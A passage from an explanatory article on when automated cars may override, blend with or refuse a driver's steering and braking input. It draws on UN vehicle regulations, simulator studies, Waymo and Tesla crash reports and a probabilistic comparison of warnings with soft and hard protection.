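Setting the point in advance helps because people can check the calculation before anything is moving. Tying the point to something the person can see also helps. Both pilots can see the airspeed, and one calls out V1.

A TCAS advisory is harder to check, because the pilot cannot see the other crew's display. The pilot has to trust the system, and unnecessary alerts may weaken that trust. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that engineers have struggled to reduce these alerts without making TCAS less safe.

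The rules for takeoffs, advisories and reactor cooling all favor finishing, but people can still physically stop. The operators at Three Mile Island misused that freedom, and a system that ignored them would probably have saved the reactor. But a system that enforced V1 as strictly would have kept the MD-83 near Detroit accelerating toward the end of the runway with a jammed elevator.

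## How does an automated car decide whether to obey a driver's sudden input?

An automated car compares the driver's input with thresholds set by its manufacturer. Sensors measure how hard and how long the driver turns the wheel, how far each pedal moves, whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking. Depending on the result, the car gives up control, combines the driver's command with its own, or suppresses the driver's command. Regulators limit which of these responses a carmaker may choose. If the car only assists, the driver's input always takes precedence. The rules allow a car to resist or delay the driver's input more as it takes over more of the driving.

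### From a pull on the wheel to an override

In most cars, the steering column contains a thin bar that twists slightly when the driver turns the wheel. A sensor measures the twist to determine the torque, or turning force, in newton-meters. A driver can hold the wheel without turning it, so some cars also have touch sensors in the rim. A camera facing the driver tracks their head and eyes.

The software then checks whether the torque stays above a threshold for a minimum time. Suppose a car returns steering to the driver once the torque has stayed above 3 newton-meters for 0.2 seconds. The figures below are invented, but they show which inputs such a rule can and cannot tell apart.

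| Event | Torque | Duration | Does the car give up the steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pothole jolts the wheel | 6 newton-meters | 0.05 seconds | No, the jolt is too short |
| The driver rests a hand on the wheel | 1 newton-meter | Several minutes | No, the torque is too low |
| The driver swerves around a fallen ladder | 5 newton-meters | 0.5 seconds | Yes |
| A startled driver's arms jerk | 5 newton-meters | 0.3 seconds | Yes |

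The minimum time filters out the pothole, but at 72 kilometers an hour the car travels 4 meters before it responds to the swerve.

If the carmaker lowers the threshold to 1 newton-meter and removes the minimum time, a bump can switch off the automated steering, and if the driver doesn't notice, nobody is steering the car. Raising the threshold to 9 newton-meters means bumps rarely switch it off, but the driver has to pull hard against the steering motor, and the moment of release becomes dangerous. While the driver pulls with 9 newton-meters and the motor resists with 8, only 1 is left to turn the wheel. If the motor stops resisting all at once, the full 9 turns the wheel, and the car may swerve much further than the driver wanted. Fading out the motor's resistance over a fraction of a second reduces the jerk.

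The threshold can also depend on the driver. A car might require less force from someone who is watching the road with both hands on the wheel than from someone looking at a phone. But a camera cannot show whether the driver has understood what is on the road.

### Blending two safe paths into a collision

With an all-or-nothing override, the car steers by itself until the driver's input passes the threshold, and then the driver has full control. With shared steering, both inputs count at the same time:

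u = a·h + (1 − a)·m

Here h is the human's command, m is the machine's, and u is the command the car carries out. The human's share, a, ranges from 0 to 1, and all-or-nothing steering uses only those two values.

Sharing control works well for small corrections. A driver can move the car a little away from a truck in the next lane without taking over completely, and the car doesn't jerk when the driver relaxes. If the driver and the motor turn the same wheel, the driver can also feel which way the car is steering.

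Blending fails when the human and the machine have different plans. Suppose an obstacle 2 meters wide is directly ahead of a car 1.8 meters wide. To miss it, the center of the car must pass at least 1.9 meters to the left or right of the obstacle's center. The driver steers to pass 2.5 meters to the left, and the machine steers to pass 2.5 meters to the right. Either path clears the obstacle by 60 centimeters. Counting left as negative, equal shares give:

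u = 0.5 × (−2.5) + 0.5 × 2.5 = 0

The car hits the obstacle in the middle. Giving the driver 80 percent of the control moves the car only 1.5 meters to the left, so it still hits the obstacle. It misses only if either the driver or the machine has more than 88 percent of the control.

A car might base the driver's share of control on the torque, for example by raising that share evenly from 0 at 1 newton-meter to 1 at 5 newton-meters. In this example, any steady pull between about 1.5 and 4.5 newton-meters would cause a collision that a harder pull, or no pull, would have avoided.

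A blend of two safe commands is reliably safe only if every command between them is safe. This is usually true of small adjustments within a lane, but not when there is an obstacle between the two paths. The software should therefore choose which side to pass on before it blends the commands. If it detects that the driver is steering to pass 2.5 meters to the left of the obstacle, and the left is clear, it can change its own plan to pass 2.1 meters to the left. Every blend then passes between 2.1 and 2.5 meters to the left and misses the obstacle. However, replanning takes time, and it cannot help if there is a van on the left. The car then has to follow one command and reject the other.

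### What UN Regulation 157 allows a car to refuse

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the most detailed rule on this question. It covers automated lane keeping, a form of level 3 (eyes-off) automation in which a car drives itself at up to 130 kilometers an hour on divided roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The paragraph numbers below come from the version in force since January 2023. Later supplements concern electromagnetic interference, start-up and lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2024) and *UN R157* (2025).

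The introduction states that there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system, at any time". The detailed paragraphs qualify this. They also distinguish overriding the system, where the driver's input takes priority while the system is still active (paragraph 2.13), from deactivating it, which switches it off.

| What the driver does | Does it override the system? | Does it deactivate the system? |
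|---|---|---|
| Steers with more than a threshold force and duration | Yes (6.3.1) | Yes, if the driver is holding the wheel and the car does not suppress the input (6.2.5.1) |
| Brakes harder than the system | Yes (6.3.2) | Only if the driver is also holding the wheel (6.2.5.1) |
| Presses the accelerator | The carmaker may allow it (6.3.3) | Only if it overrides the system and the driver is also holding the wheel (6.2.5.1) |
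| Uses the off switch | Not applicable | Yes, if the driver has control of the steering (6.2.4) |
| Takes hold of the wheel after a takeover request | Not by itself | Yes, if the driver is attentive (6.2.5.2) |

The condition about holding the wheel prevents an accident when a driver brakes suddenly with both hands off it. The car brakes but keeps steering, and it must also ask the driver to take over (6.3.4). If the driver doesn't respond, it begins a controlled stop, normally at least 10 seconds after the request. The off switch needs protection against accidental use, such as requiring a double press.

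The steering threshold must vary with how attentive the driver is. The car can treat the driver as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road, are looking at the mirrors, or are moving their head mainly for the driving task (6.3.1.1). The regulation gives no figure for the force or duration of the steering input. The carmaker chooses both and justifies them to the approval authority's testers, so the same pull on the wheel may override the automation in one model but not in another.

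After a takeover request, an attentive driver needs only to take hold of the wheel to regain control. Because the car has just prompted the driver to do this, a light touch is much better evidence of what the driver wants than it would have been a minute earlier.

The car may reduce or suppress any steering, braking or accelerator input if it detects an "imminent collision risk due to this driver input" (paragraph 6.3.6). During an emergency maneuver, it may also delay deactivation until the risk of collision has disappeared (paragraph 6.2.5.3).

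Suppose the braking car from the first section had been driving itself under Regulation 157 when the driver pulled the wheel toward the van. The car was slowing by 8 meters per second every second, and the regulation counts automatic braking above 5 as an emergency maneuver. Paragraph 6.3.6 would have allowed the car to suppress the pull because it created a risk of hitting the van. If the left lane had been empty, that paragraph would not have applied, and a firm enough pull would have overridden the automatic steering. The car could still have delayed deactivation during the emergency maneuver, leaving the driver to steer while it braked.

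The introduction therefore overstates what the driver can do. But the exception is fairly narrow, because it applies only when the driver's own input causes the danger. It does not allow a car to reject a swerve just because braking looks like the better plan.

The exception also relies on the same sensors whose error the driver may be trying to correct. If the "van" is only a reflection, the car may lawfully refuse the driver's input by mistake. The paragraphs on ending an emergency maneuver have a similar weakness. If the car brakes hard for a shadow while a truck is close behind, the maneuver ends under paragraph 5.3.3 only when the risk of collision disappears or the driver deactivates the system, and paragraph 6.2.5.3 allows deactivation to be delayed until the risk disappears. The software judges the risk in both cases, so the driver may be unable to end the braking while the car still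 detects an obstacle. The accelerator may not help, because the carmaker need not let it override the system, and pressing it must not cause the system to break the regulation's other requirements. The driver could still steer into an empty lane.

Both emergency paragraphs are permissions, not requirements, so one carmaker may build in strong protection against a driver steering into a van, another may let the driver do it, and both cars can be approved.

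A car's hardware also affects how completely it can suppress the driver's steering. If a shaft connects the steering wheel to the road wheels, the steering motor has to overpower the driver. A steer-by-wire car has no such mechanical connection in normal driving, so its software can ignore the driver's input. Researchers have used simulators to test how drivers react when this happens.

### Driver assistance and automatic braking

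*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers level 2 systems, which the driver has to supervise. As first adopted, it requires that the driver be able to override or deactivate the system safely at any time (paragraph 5.1.4). Overriding the steering must not take more than 50 newtons of force (5.5.3.4.1.4). This is roughly the weight of 5 kilograms, or a torque of 9.5 newton-meters on a steering wheel 38 centimeters across.

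The 50-newton limit applies wherever the driver is looking. The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes, mainly so that it can warn a driver who has stopped supervising. It must give a warning once the driver has looked away from the road for 5 seconds, and eventually stop if the driver ignores the warnings. A driver can count as visually engaged again after looking back at the road for only 0.2 seconds, which is hardly enough time to understand an emergency.

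The override paragraphs of Regulation 171 have no equivalent of Regulation 157's exception for inputs that would cause a collision. Regulation 171 instead requires the carmaker to keep the system's actions mild enough for the driver to correct safely, allowing for reaction time (5.3.6.1). The carmaker could do this by capping how strongly the system can steer, for instance. Boeing similarly limited MCAS so that pilots could always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

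The weakness of these paragraphs is that they don't prevent a startled driver from steering a level 2 car into a van. That risk is reasonable if the driver really is supervising, but not if the driver has been looking at a phone.

Automatic emergency braking may still intervene just after a driver takes control from another system. Regulation 171 forbids the assistance system from switching it off or suppressing it, and Regulation 157 requires it to stay on after the driver deactivates the lane keeping system.

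A separate UN rule for passenger cars, Regulation 152, requires that the driver be able to interrupt automatic emergency braking. The driver can do this with any positive action that indicates awareness of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the turn signal. Using the turn signal is decent evidence of awareness, since few people do it in a panic. Flooring the accelerator is much weaker evidence, because drivers sometimes stamp on it when they mean to brake. Japan has decided to require new cars with automatic transmissions from 2028 to have software that limits acceleration when a driver stamps on the accelerator with an obstacle just ahead.

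The US standard on automatic emergency braking, issued in 2024, gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply. It requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour, and to brake automatically for one at up to 90. In some of the tests, the driver brakes too gently and the car has to brake harder. This conflict is easy to settle because the driver and the system are both slowing the car.

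The US standard also bars carmakers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to turn the braking off, except in police vehicles. The ban does not determine what should happen when a driver steers or accelerates after the braking has begun. In the tests, the driver releases the accelerator after the collision warning, so a car can pass them without showing how it would respond if the driver kept pressing.

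### When the car may delay handing over

Under SAE's definitions of automation levels, a level 2 system disengages "immediately upon driver request", according to the table in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. SAE allows level 4 and 5 systems to delay a disengagement that the user has requested.

The delay is easier to justify at these levels because the car does not rely on a person to keep it safe. The user may be asleep, drunk or in the back seat. The car could finish a lane change or wait until the person is holding the wheel before handing over. But SAE's document only defines terms. It does not limit how long a car may wait, so a delay could amount to a refusal.

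The European Union already applies a version of this to cars that park themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the parking system to stay active until deactivation is complete. In one approval test, a person inside the moving car uses its controls, and the car then continues "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer". The carmaker therefore decides how the car responds to the intervention, and the authority checks that the car behaves as declared. The stakes are lower than on a highway because these cars may not exceed 30 kilometers an hour. At that speed, hard braking can stop a car in about 4 meters, so the car can nearly always reach a safe state quickly.

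New UN rules for automated driving systems extend this approach to cars at level 3 and above. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written by lawyers shortly before the rules were adopted, explains that a carmaker must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must do so in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which the authorities review. The system must also guard against foreseeable misuse, for example by disabling the manual controls while it is driving.

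Disabling the controls is the strongest protection against mistaken input in any of these rules. Under Regulation 157's exception, a car can suppress an input only after detecting that it would cause a collision, whereas a car with disabled controls ignores every input, including one from a passenger who has seen something the sensors missed. This suits a robotaxi whose passengers may be children or drunk, provided they can still ask the car to stop. It is harder to justify in a private car with an alert, licensed driver, where the safety case would have to show that disabling the controls prevents more harm from wrongly obeying the driver than it causes by wrongly ignoring them.

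The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, and they are due to take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). In early December 2026, the binding version, Regulation 185, was still legally a draft. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object.

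The United States is not bound by that version because it belongs to a different agreement, under which the UN forum issues the same technical rules as a template. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, sought public comments on the draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which explains that each country decides through its own process whether to adopt all, part or none of the template.

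The rules may soon change again, since the UN working group expects at least two rounds of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation 157 will also remain alongside the new regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposed supplement that would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they already have approval under the new regulation. A carmaker could then seek approval for such a system under either Regulation 157, which lets the driver override it in most situations, or the new regulation, which can allow disabled controls.

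## What do drivers do when the car is already taking evasive action?

Whether a car should obey a driver's sudden input depends partly on how often drivers intervene during an emergency maneuver and how often they improve the outcome. Researchers have studied both questions, mostly in driving simulators, and their results vary widely. On a test track in Virginia, almost all drivers let the car finish its maneuver, but in a Japanese simulator, 18 of 42 drivers tried to steer while the car was braking.

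### A cardboard box on a test track

In *Human Factors of Driving Automation*, Britten and Hankey (2023) report testing 36 people aged 30 to 75 at Virginia Tech in a car that seemed to drive itself. An experimenter in the back seat was actually steering with a second set of controls. The researchers had told participants that these controls were a backup. Each participant first spent about two hours on public roads, switching 20 times between manual driving, level 2 and level 3.

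The emergency came at the end, on a closed track. The car was following another vehicle at 45 miles an hour when a cardboard box came into view in its lane. The car braked and stopped about 9 meters short of the box for some participants and swerved around it for the others. Both maneuvers reached about 0.3 g, which is firm but far from the tires' limit.

*Do you trust me?* (2023), a journal article about the same experiment, covers the 34 participants with usable video. Eleven reached for the controls, and only two took over. Both took over by braking, 2.3 and 3.0 seconds after the maneuver began. One then steered around the box and stopped, and the other let the car complete its lane change before stopping. Both interventions were safe but unnecessary.

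Because only two of the 34 drivers intervened, the true rate for drivers like these could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 20 percent. Inattention does not explain why so few intervened, because 22 of the 34, including both who took over, were looking at the road ahead when the maneuver began.

The article concludes that most participants had come to trust the car within a couple of hours. That is plausible, but the researchers did not ask participants about trust, and they may instead have been relaxed because they knew the person in the back seat could brake.

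Trust of this kind can also stop drivers from intervening when they should. *Do you trust me?* cites test-track experiments with level 2 systems in which some drivers hit an obstacle that the car would not avoid, even though they had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. In one experiment, 21 of 76 drivers crashed.

### Braking hard at 100 kilometers an hour

Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka of the Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI) studied more violent maneuvers in *Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles*. In their simulator, the driver's intervention cancelled the car's emergency maneuver. The risk of a collision fell when the next lane was empty and rose when it held another vehicle. Some drivers steered into that vehicle. Others steered, which released the automatic brakes, and hit the obstacle at a higher speed, as the car in the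 opening example might have done.

In a second experiment, the car avoided the obstacle by steering. Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka (2023), in *Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles (Second Report)*, found that many drivers intervened, and that those who intervened while the car was swerving hardest tended to increase the risk. This makes physical sense, because a car in a sharp swerve has little grip to spare and the right steering angle changes from moment to moment.

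JARI then tested a simulated car that counteracts the driver's steering during emergency braking. Kuriyama, Homma and Kodaka (2024) recruited 42 of the institute's employees for *Subjective Acceptability of Canceling a Driver Steering Intervention during Emergency Manoeuvre*. The car was traveling at 100 kilometers an hour, two seconds behind another car, when the car in front hit a wreck and stopped. The automation began braking 0.3 seconds later, at up to 9 meters per second squared, but it did not have quite enough room and hit the car in front after about three seconds, at 23 kilometers an hour. If the driver tried to steer, the steering motor turned the wheel back toward the center with up to 15 newton-meters of torque, and the car kept braking in a straight line.

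For half of the participants, another car was in the right lane, about 5 meters behind, so swerving right would have caused a collision and blocking the swerve was the better choice. For the other half, the right lane was empty, so blocking the swerve was a mistake because it could have avoided the crash altogether.

Eight of 21 drivers steered when a car was alongside, and 10 of 21 steered when the next lane was empty. The groups are small, but the similar numbers don't suggest that most drivers checked the lane before steering. A driver who pulls on the wheel in the first second or two of hard braking has therefore probably noticed an obstacle, but may not have found a safe way around it.

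### Why do the two results differ?

The experiments in Virginia and Japan differed in almost every respect that might affect a driver's decision.

| | Virginia Tech | JARI's braking test |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Real car with an experimenter in the back seat | Moving simulator |
| Strength of the maneuver | About 0.3 g | About 0.9 g |
| Result if the driver did nothing | The car avoided the box | The car hit the vehicle in front |
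| Experience beforehand | About two hours on public roads | Short practice drives, then a test of emergency steering |
| Instructions | How to use each mode, and how to switch it off | Drivers may act if they think the car cannot avoid a crash |
| Drivers who intervened | 2 of 34 | 18 of 42 |

The instructions alone could account for much of the gap. JARI told its participants that an emergency maneuver might fail and that they could decide whether to act. They had also just been through another emergency, and they had more reason to act because their car was about to crash, while the Virginia drivers could see that theirs was slowing down in good time.

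Varying these influences within a single experiment can separate them in a way that comparing two experiments cannot. In *Driver-initiated take-overs during critical braking maneuvers in automated driving*, Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring (2022) ran two simulator studies with 100 participants in total. They manipulated trust by making the automation more or less reliable during an earlier drive, and they varied the gap to the vehicle in front. Drivers were more likely to take over when they trusted the automation less and when the gap was shorter. According to *Do you trust me?*, the drivers took over in about 16 to 26 percent of cases, with gaps of a third of a second or less.

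Drivers also take over when they doubt that the car has detected something. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, put 23 of JARI's own researchers in a simulated car that had to pass a stopped vehicle by using the oncoming lane. The system could handle every scenario safely, but the participants did not know this and overrode it in 57 of 276 maneuvers. They intervened in 8 of 92 maneuvers when no other traffic was coming, 15 of 92 when oncoming cars were near, and 34 of 92 when an oncoming car was far away. In the last case, they were unsure that the system had detected the oncoming car.

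About half of these interventions came before the car had begun to pull out, and nearly a third came as it was moving into the oncoming lane. Some drivers stepped in because they thought the car was stopping too close to the stopped vehicle, and others because they thought it was stopping too far away. The drivers were experts in driver behavior and automotive engineering, and they intervened even though nothing had gone wrong. Carmakers should therefore expect a steady number of overrides that reflect only driving preferences. A screen showing that the car has detected a distant vehicle might prevent some of them, although the simulator already displayed nearby traffic and drivers still had doubts.

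### How well do drivers finish the maneuver?

A driver who takes over in the middle of a swerve has to finish it. In *What happens when drivers of automated vehicles take over control* (Roche, Becker and Thüring, 2022), 60 people in a simulator took over while the car was swerving around an obstacle. Each did this eight times, prompted by a sound. They responded very quickly and judged correctly which situations were more dangerous, but they braked and steered more than they needed to, which increased the risk of leaving the lane or crashing. In an earlier experiment on automatic braking, drivers similarly slowed too sharply or changed lanes unnecessarily.

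These drivers had to take over on cue, so they may have done worse than people who choose when to intervene. Someone who decides to intervene has at least some idea of what to do. The two Virginia drivers who took over by choice handled the car well, but their maneuver was gentle, so they are only weak evidence that drivers do better when they choose to take over.

The studies suggest that drivers are most likely to intervene when the gap is short and the maneuver looks as if it may fail, which is also when they have the least time to look around and a steering error does the most damage. If so, a low rate of interventions in everyday driving should not reassure carmakers.

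### Stiffening the wheel or disconnecting it

In 2014, Inagaki and Makoto Itoh, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, published a simulator comparison of three ways to stop a driver from changing lanes into a car in the blind spot. The first was an audible warning. The second, soft protection, made the steering wheel stiffer. The third, hard protection, cancelled the driver's input and steered the car itself. Hard protection prevented the most collisions. Soft protection did about as well as the warning, which suggests that drivers who had decided to change lanes pushed through the resistance.

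Itoh later worked on the same problem with Husam Muslim. In their *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, each group of ten drivers made 40 dangerous lane changes in a simulator.

| Type of help | Collisions in 40 dangerous lane changes |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Soft protection | 10 |
| Adaptive protection | 5 |
| Hard protection | 0 |

The adaptive system in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2021) chose between soft and hard protection according to what the driver could see. It intervened when the driver turned the wheel more than about 5 degrees toward a lane with a vehicle in the danger area. If part of that vehicle was visible through the window or in a mirror, or if the vehicle was approaching fast from behind, the system stiffened the wheel, but the driver could still overcome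 the resistance. If the vehicle was entirely in the blind spot, the system disconnected the steering wheel from the tires and steered away. It sounded a warning three seconds before returning steering control to the driver.

This approach follows the principle that nobody should have more authority than ability. A driver who can see the other car may have a reason for moving toward it, but one who cannot see it has no basis for insisting. The approach allowed five collisions that full hard protection would probably have prevented, presumably because some drivers failed to notice a car they could have seen, or misjudged its speed.

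The perfect score for hard protection depended on the hazards. In an earlier experiment described in the same paper, 48 drivers also met dangers that the systems could not detect, such as a fast car coming up from behind. There were 39 collisions in 96 lane changes with soft protection and 43 in 96 with hard protection, so disconnecting the driver gave no advantage. In one scenario, the system or the driver broke off the lane change to avoid a car in the blind spot, and the car in front then stopped suddenly. Keeping a driver out of one lane is safe only if the other lane stays safe, and a system that monitors only the lane it is guarding cannot detect hazards in the other.

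Practice made a large difference. Muslim and Itoh had 42 people return to the simulator on four days over a month. On the first day, without help, they had 77 collisions in 168 dangerous lane changes. With the adaptive system they had 26 on the second day, 8 on the third and none on the fourth, after training in how to respond to it. No comparison group practiced without the system, so some of this improvement may have come from meeting the same four kinds of hazard repeatedly. Few car buyers would receive similar training.

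### Do drivers accept being refused?

Drivers in the 2014 experiment accepted hard protection as readily as soft protection, but drivers in Muslim and Itoh's experiment trusted the adaptive system more than the hard one. JARI asked people about a refusal they had just experienced, which helps explain why opinions vary.

Kuriyama and colleagues questioned the 18 drivers whose steering the car had cancelled. Of the eight who had a car alongside, four were at least slightly satisfied. Of the ten who had an empty lane beside them, only one was, and seven were dissatisfied. Several said they had wanted to escape to the right. Their objection was reasonable, because the car blocked a swerve that could have worked. Regulation 157 lets a car delay deactivation during an emergency maneuver, but a separate provision lets it suppress a driver's input only if the input itself creates an imminent risk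 of collision. Swerving into an empty lane did not create that risk.

The drivers objected less to the general idea of being overridden. Six of the eight in the first group and six of the ten in the second said they could accept a car that ignored their steering to prevent a worse crash. Support in the second group rose when the researchers asked the drivers to imagine that the car had stopped in time. This suggests that people judge a refusal partly by its result, which cannot be known in advance.

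Some participants doubted that current systems were good enough to be trusted with the decision, but said better technology would change their minds. One disliked the thought of dying without having made the last decision. Another would accept being killed by their own mistake, but not the car ignoring the driver's input and killing someone else. One said the car could refuse the driver's input if the dealer or manufacturer had explained this beforehand.

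Work by Inagaki and colleagues also indicates that drivers more readily accept help with something they have failed to do than a ban on something they want to do. JARI's results fit this, since the complaints were mainly about not being able to swerve. Drivers might therefore accept a system more readily if it adds a correction to their input instead of cancelling it, for instance by helping them steer around the obstacle when the lane is free.

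All of these figures come from small groups in simulators, and JARI's participants worked for a car research institute. Surveying drivers whose own cars had blocked their steering would be more informative, but such cases are probably rare.

### Touching the wheel is not the same as regaining control

In most research on takeovers, the car asks the driver to take control. That situation is different, but the research is still relevant to emergency maneuvers because it shows how quickly someone who was not driving can begin to drive well.

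In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled the results of 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from less than a second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already practiced a takeover, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. In the opening example, the car needed only 2.5 seconds to stop, so an average driver would have started to respond after the car had stopped. Drivers may well react sooner to a sudden jolt than to a request to take over, but they won't necessarily react better.

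Takeover time usually ends when the driver first brakes, steers or grips the wheel. A person can do any of these by reflex, before understanding what is happening. In a 2014 simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over before their steering became stable. That was routine driving, so the figure does not apply directly to a two-second swerve, but it shows that full control can come long after the driver first touches the controls.

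Another simulator experiment found that crashes depended on how late the driver began to avoid the obstacle, and that slow takeovers did not predict them. Drivers who crashed had typically waited until they were less than about 3.3 seconds from hitting it. A driver who took the wheel within a second but spent too long deciding what to do could be less safe than one who took it later and began avoiding the obstacle promptly.

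These findings matter for arbitration because a car can easily detect that a driver has touched the controls, but not whether the driver understands the situation. If the car hands over full control at the first touch, it does so when the driver is least prepared. One alternative is to share the steering for a while. In a simulator experiment with 30 people, drivers who shared the wheel with the automation after a takeover kept to a steadier path than those who received full control at once. But they also passed closer to obstacles, and they and the automation pulled against each other more when time was short. Sharing therefore seems to work best when drivers have more time and need less help.

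### Distraction, alcohol and sleep

Distraction affects both how soon drivers take over and what they do next. In one simulator experiment, people whose car had been driving itself, some watching the road and others reading from a tablet, noticed a stationary vehicle later than people who had been driving by hand, and then swerved around it faster and more erratically. Literature reviews find that holding a device delays the takeover, while tasks that leave the hands free mainly affect how well the person drives afterward. Someone who was watching a film may therefore take the wheel quickly and still drive poorly.

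Alcohol has received less attention. In 2018, Wiedemann and colleagues gave 36 drivers either a placebo or enough alcohol to reach a blood level of 0.05 or 0.08 percent, then had them take over from a simulated automated car. At 0.08 percent, the legal limit in most US states, drivers took longer to take over and controlled speed and steering less well. The effects at 0.05 percent were smaller and less certain. The experiment did not test whether drunk drivers are more inclined to override a car that is handling an emergency correctly, which would be more useful for a designer to know when choosing between soft and hard protection.

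Sleepy drivers pose a different problem, because a lack of input could mean that the driver is asleep or is satisfied with what the car is doing. In *Bringing a Vehicle to a Controlled Stop*, Saito, Itoh and Inagaki tried to distinguish the two by testing whether the driver would complete a partial steering correction. When the car was about one second from drifting out of its lane, the system steered just enough to keep it half a meter inside the line and left it there. An alert driver would naturally steer back to the middle. If the driver did not do so within 10 seconds, the system treated the car as unsupervised, returned it to the middle of the lane and slowed it gently to a stop.

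Twenty students tested the system after lunch, in a warm room, on an hour-long simulated drive down a straight road. The system sometimes brought the car safely to a stop after the driver had fallen asleep. But it did not identify sleepy drivers reliably or promptly, because people can be very drowsy without drifting and can drift while awake.

The idea resembles the countdown before an aircraft's automatic emergency descent. The car stays safe while the system collects evidence, so waiting adds little risk. The same approach would not work during an emergency maneuver, because 10 seconds is several times longer than the whole event. The car would have to find out beforehand whether the driver was awake, and use that information during the emergency.

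In Saito's design, the driver could cancel the stop by pressing the accelerator, which returned the car to 100 kilometers an hour. That suits a driver who has woken up, but it is a weakness because a sleeping driver can also press the pedal.

### Two Waymo crashes

The Information, a technology news site, reported that a safety driver dozed off in June 2018 while alone in a test minivan from Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent. The software had been driving the minivan on a California highway without trouble until the sleeping driver's foot touched the accelerator, which switched the software off. Nobody was then steering, and the minivan hit the median.

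The driver in the second crash was awake. In October 2018, a Waymo car was driving itself in Mountain View, California, when a car to its left began to move into its lane. The safety driver took over and steered right, into the path of a motorcycle coming up from behind. The collision injured the rider.

Waymo said that the driver had been watching the car on the left and had missed the motorcycle. It simulated the situation and reported that its software would have slowed the car slightly and stayed in the lane, avoiding both vehicles. If so, the car was wrong to yield, since its sensors cover every direction at once and it had more information than the driver. The claim deserves some caution because it comes from the company whose software it vindicates, and because the simulation relied on assumptions about how the other drivers would have behaved. Still, the driver made the same error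 as JARI's drivers did when they steered toward an occupied lane, despite being trained and paid to pay attention.

Two crashes don't show how often safety drivers make things better. A takeover that prevents a collision leaves no crash to examine, so companies generally have to estimate what would have happened without it.

### Switching off the steering by accident

The largest set of road data concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in an investigation it closed in April 2024. It excluded about half, for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault, and categorized the remaining 467. In 111 of these (24 percent), the car left the road after the driver inadvertently switched off the automatic steering.

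In *レベル２はハンズオンでなければならないか？* ("Must level 2 be hands-on?"), Inagaki (2020) had described how this can happen. The problem starts when drivers must hold the wheel for long periods without disturbing the automatic steering. Sooner or later, a driver pushes the wheel a little too hard, and the automatic steering may switch off without the driver noticing. On the Teslas, cruise control could remain on after the automatic steering had switched off, so the car did not slow down, which would have revealed the change.

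The 111 crashes do not show how common accidental overrides are, because NHTSA's count leaves out drivers who noticed the change in time to avoid crashing. It also leaves out cases where an easy override helped someone steer away from danger. The crashes do show that yielding to a light, unintended push can lead to a crash, a risk that is easy to forget when discussing startled drivers and dramatic swerves.

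Making the automatic steering harder to override would reduce these crashes, but Inagaki points out that a system that ignores inputs it classifies as inappropriate may also reject a correction from a driver who has rightly begun to doubt its steering. A better remedy is to let the driver's push move the car at once, but keep the automatic steering ready to resume until the system detects evidence that the driver is steering, such as a steady series of small corrections. This would barely hinder a driver who meant to take over, and it would keep the car on the road if the driver had only pushed the wheel while shifting in the seat.

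## Can one calculate whether the human or the machine should prevail?

A designer can calculate whether the human or the machine should prevail from estimates of how often each is wrong and how much harm each error does. The calculation is short, but the estimates are hard to obtain, and modest changes in them can reverse the answer.

### A computer that can misread the driver and the road

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) compared warnings, soft protection and hard protection mathematically. In one of their two cases, a driver is about to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind in the next lane. The computer has to detect the lane change, for instance from the driver's repeated glances at the side mirror, and then judge whether it is safe, and it can get either step wrong.

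- **A** means that the driver really is changing lanes, and **NA** that the driver is not.
- **U** means that the lane change really is unsafe, and **S** that it is safe.
- **Quotation marks** show the computer's conclusion, so "U" means that the computer has classified the lane change as unsafe, rightly or wrongly.
- **BO** means that the driver breaks off the lane change.
- **P(x|y)** is the probability of x given y. P("U"|S), for example, is the chance of a false alarm.

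Suppose the driver is changing lanes and the lane change is unsafe. The computer can help only if it detects the lane change and also recognizes the danger. If its two kinds of error are independent, the chance that it gets both right is P("A"|A) × P("U"|U). Hard protection then prevents the accident, because the driver cannot override it. With soft protection or a warning, the driver also has to give up the lane change, which adds a third factor:

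Hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)

Warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)

For example, a computer might detect 90 percent of lane changes and 95 percent of dangers, while 70 percent of drivers give way to a stiffer wheel (soft protection) and 50 percent to a warning. Hard protection, which does not depend on the driver giving way, would then prevent about 86 percent of the accidents, soft protection 60 percent and a warning 43 percent.

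If the lane change is safe, the computer wrongly opposes it with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|S), whichever kind of help it gives. With a 2 percent false alarm rate, it wrongly opposes 1.8 percent of safe lane changes. A mistaken warning is only annoying, and a driver can override mistaken soft protection, but mistaken hard protection prevents the lane change.

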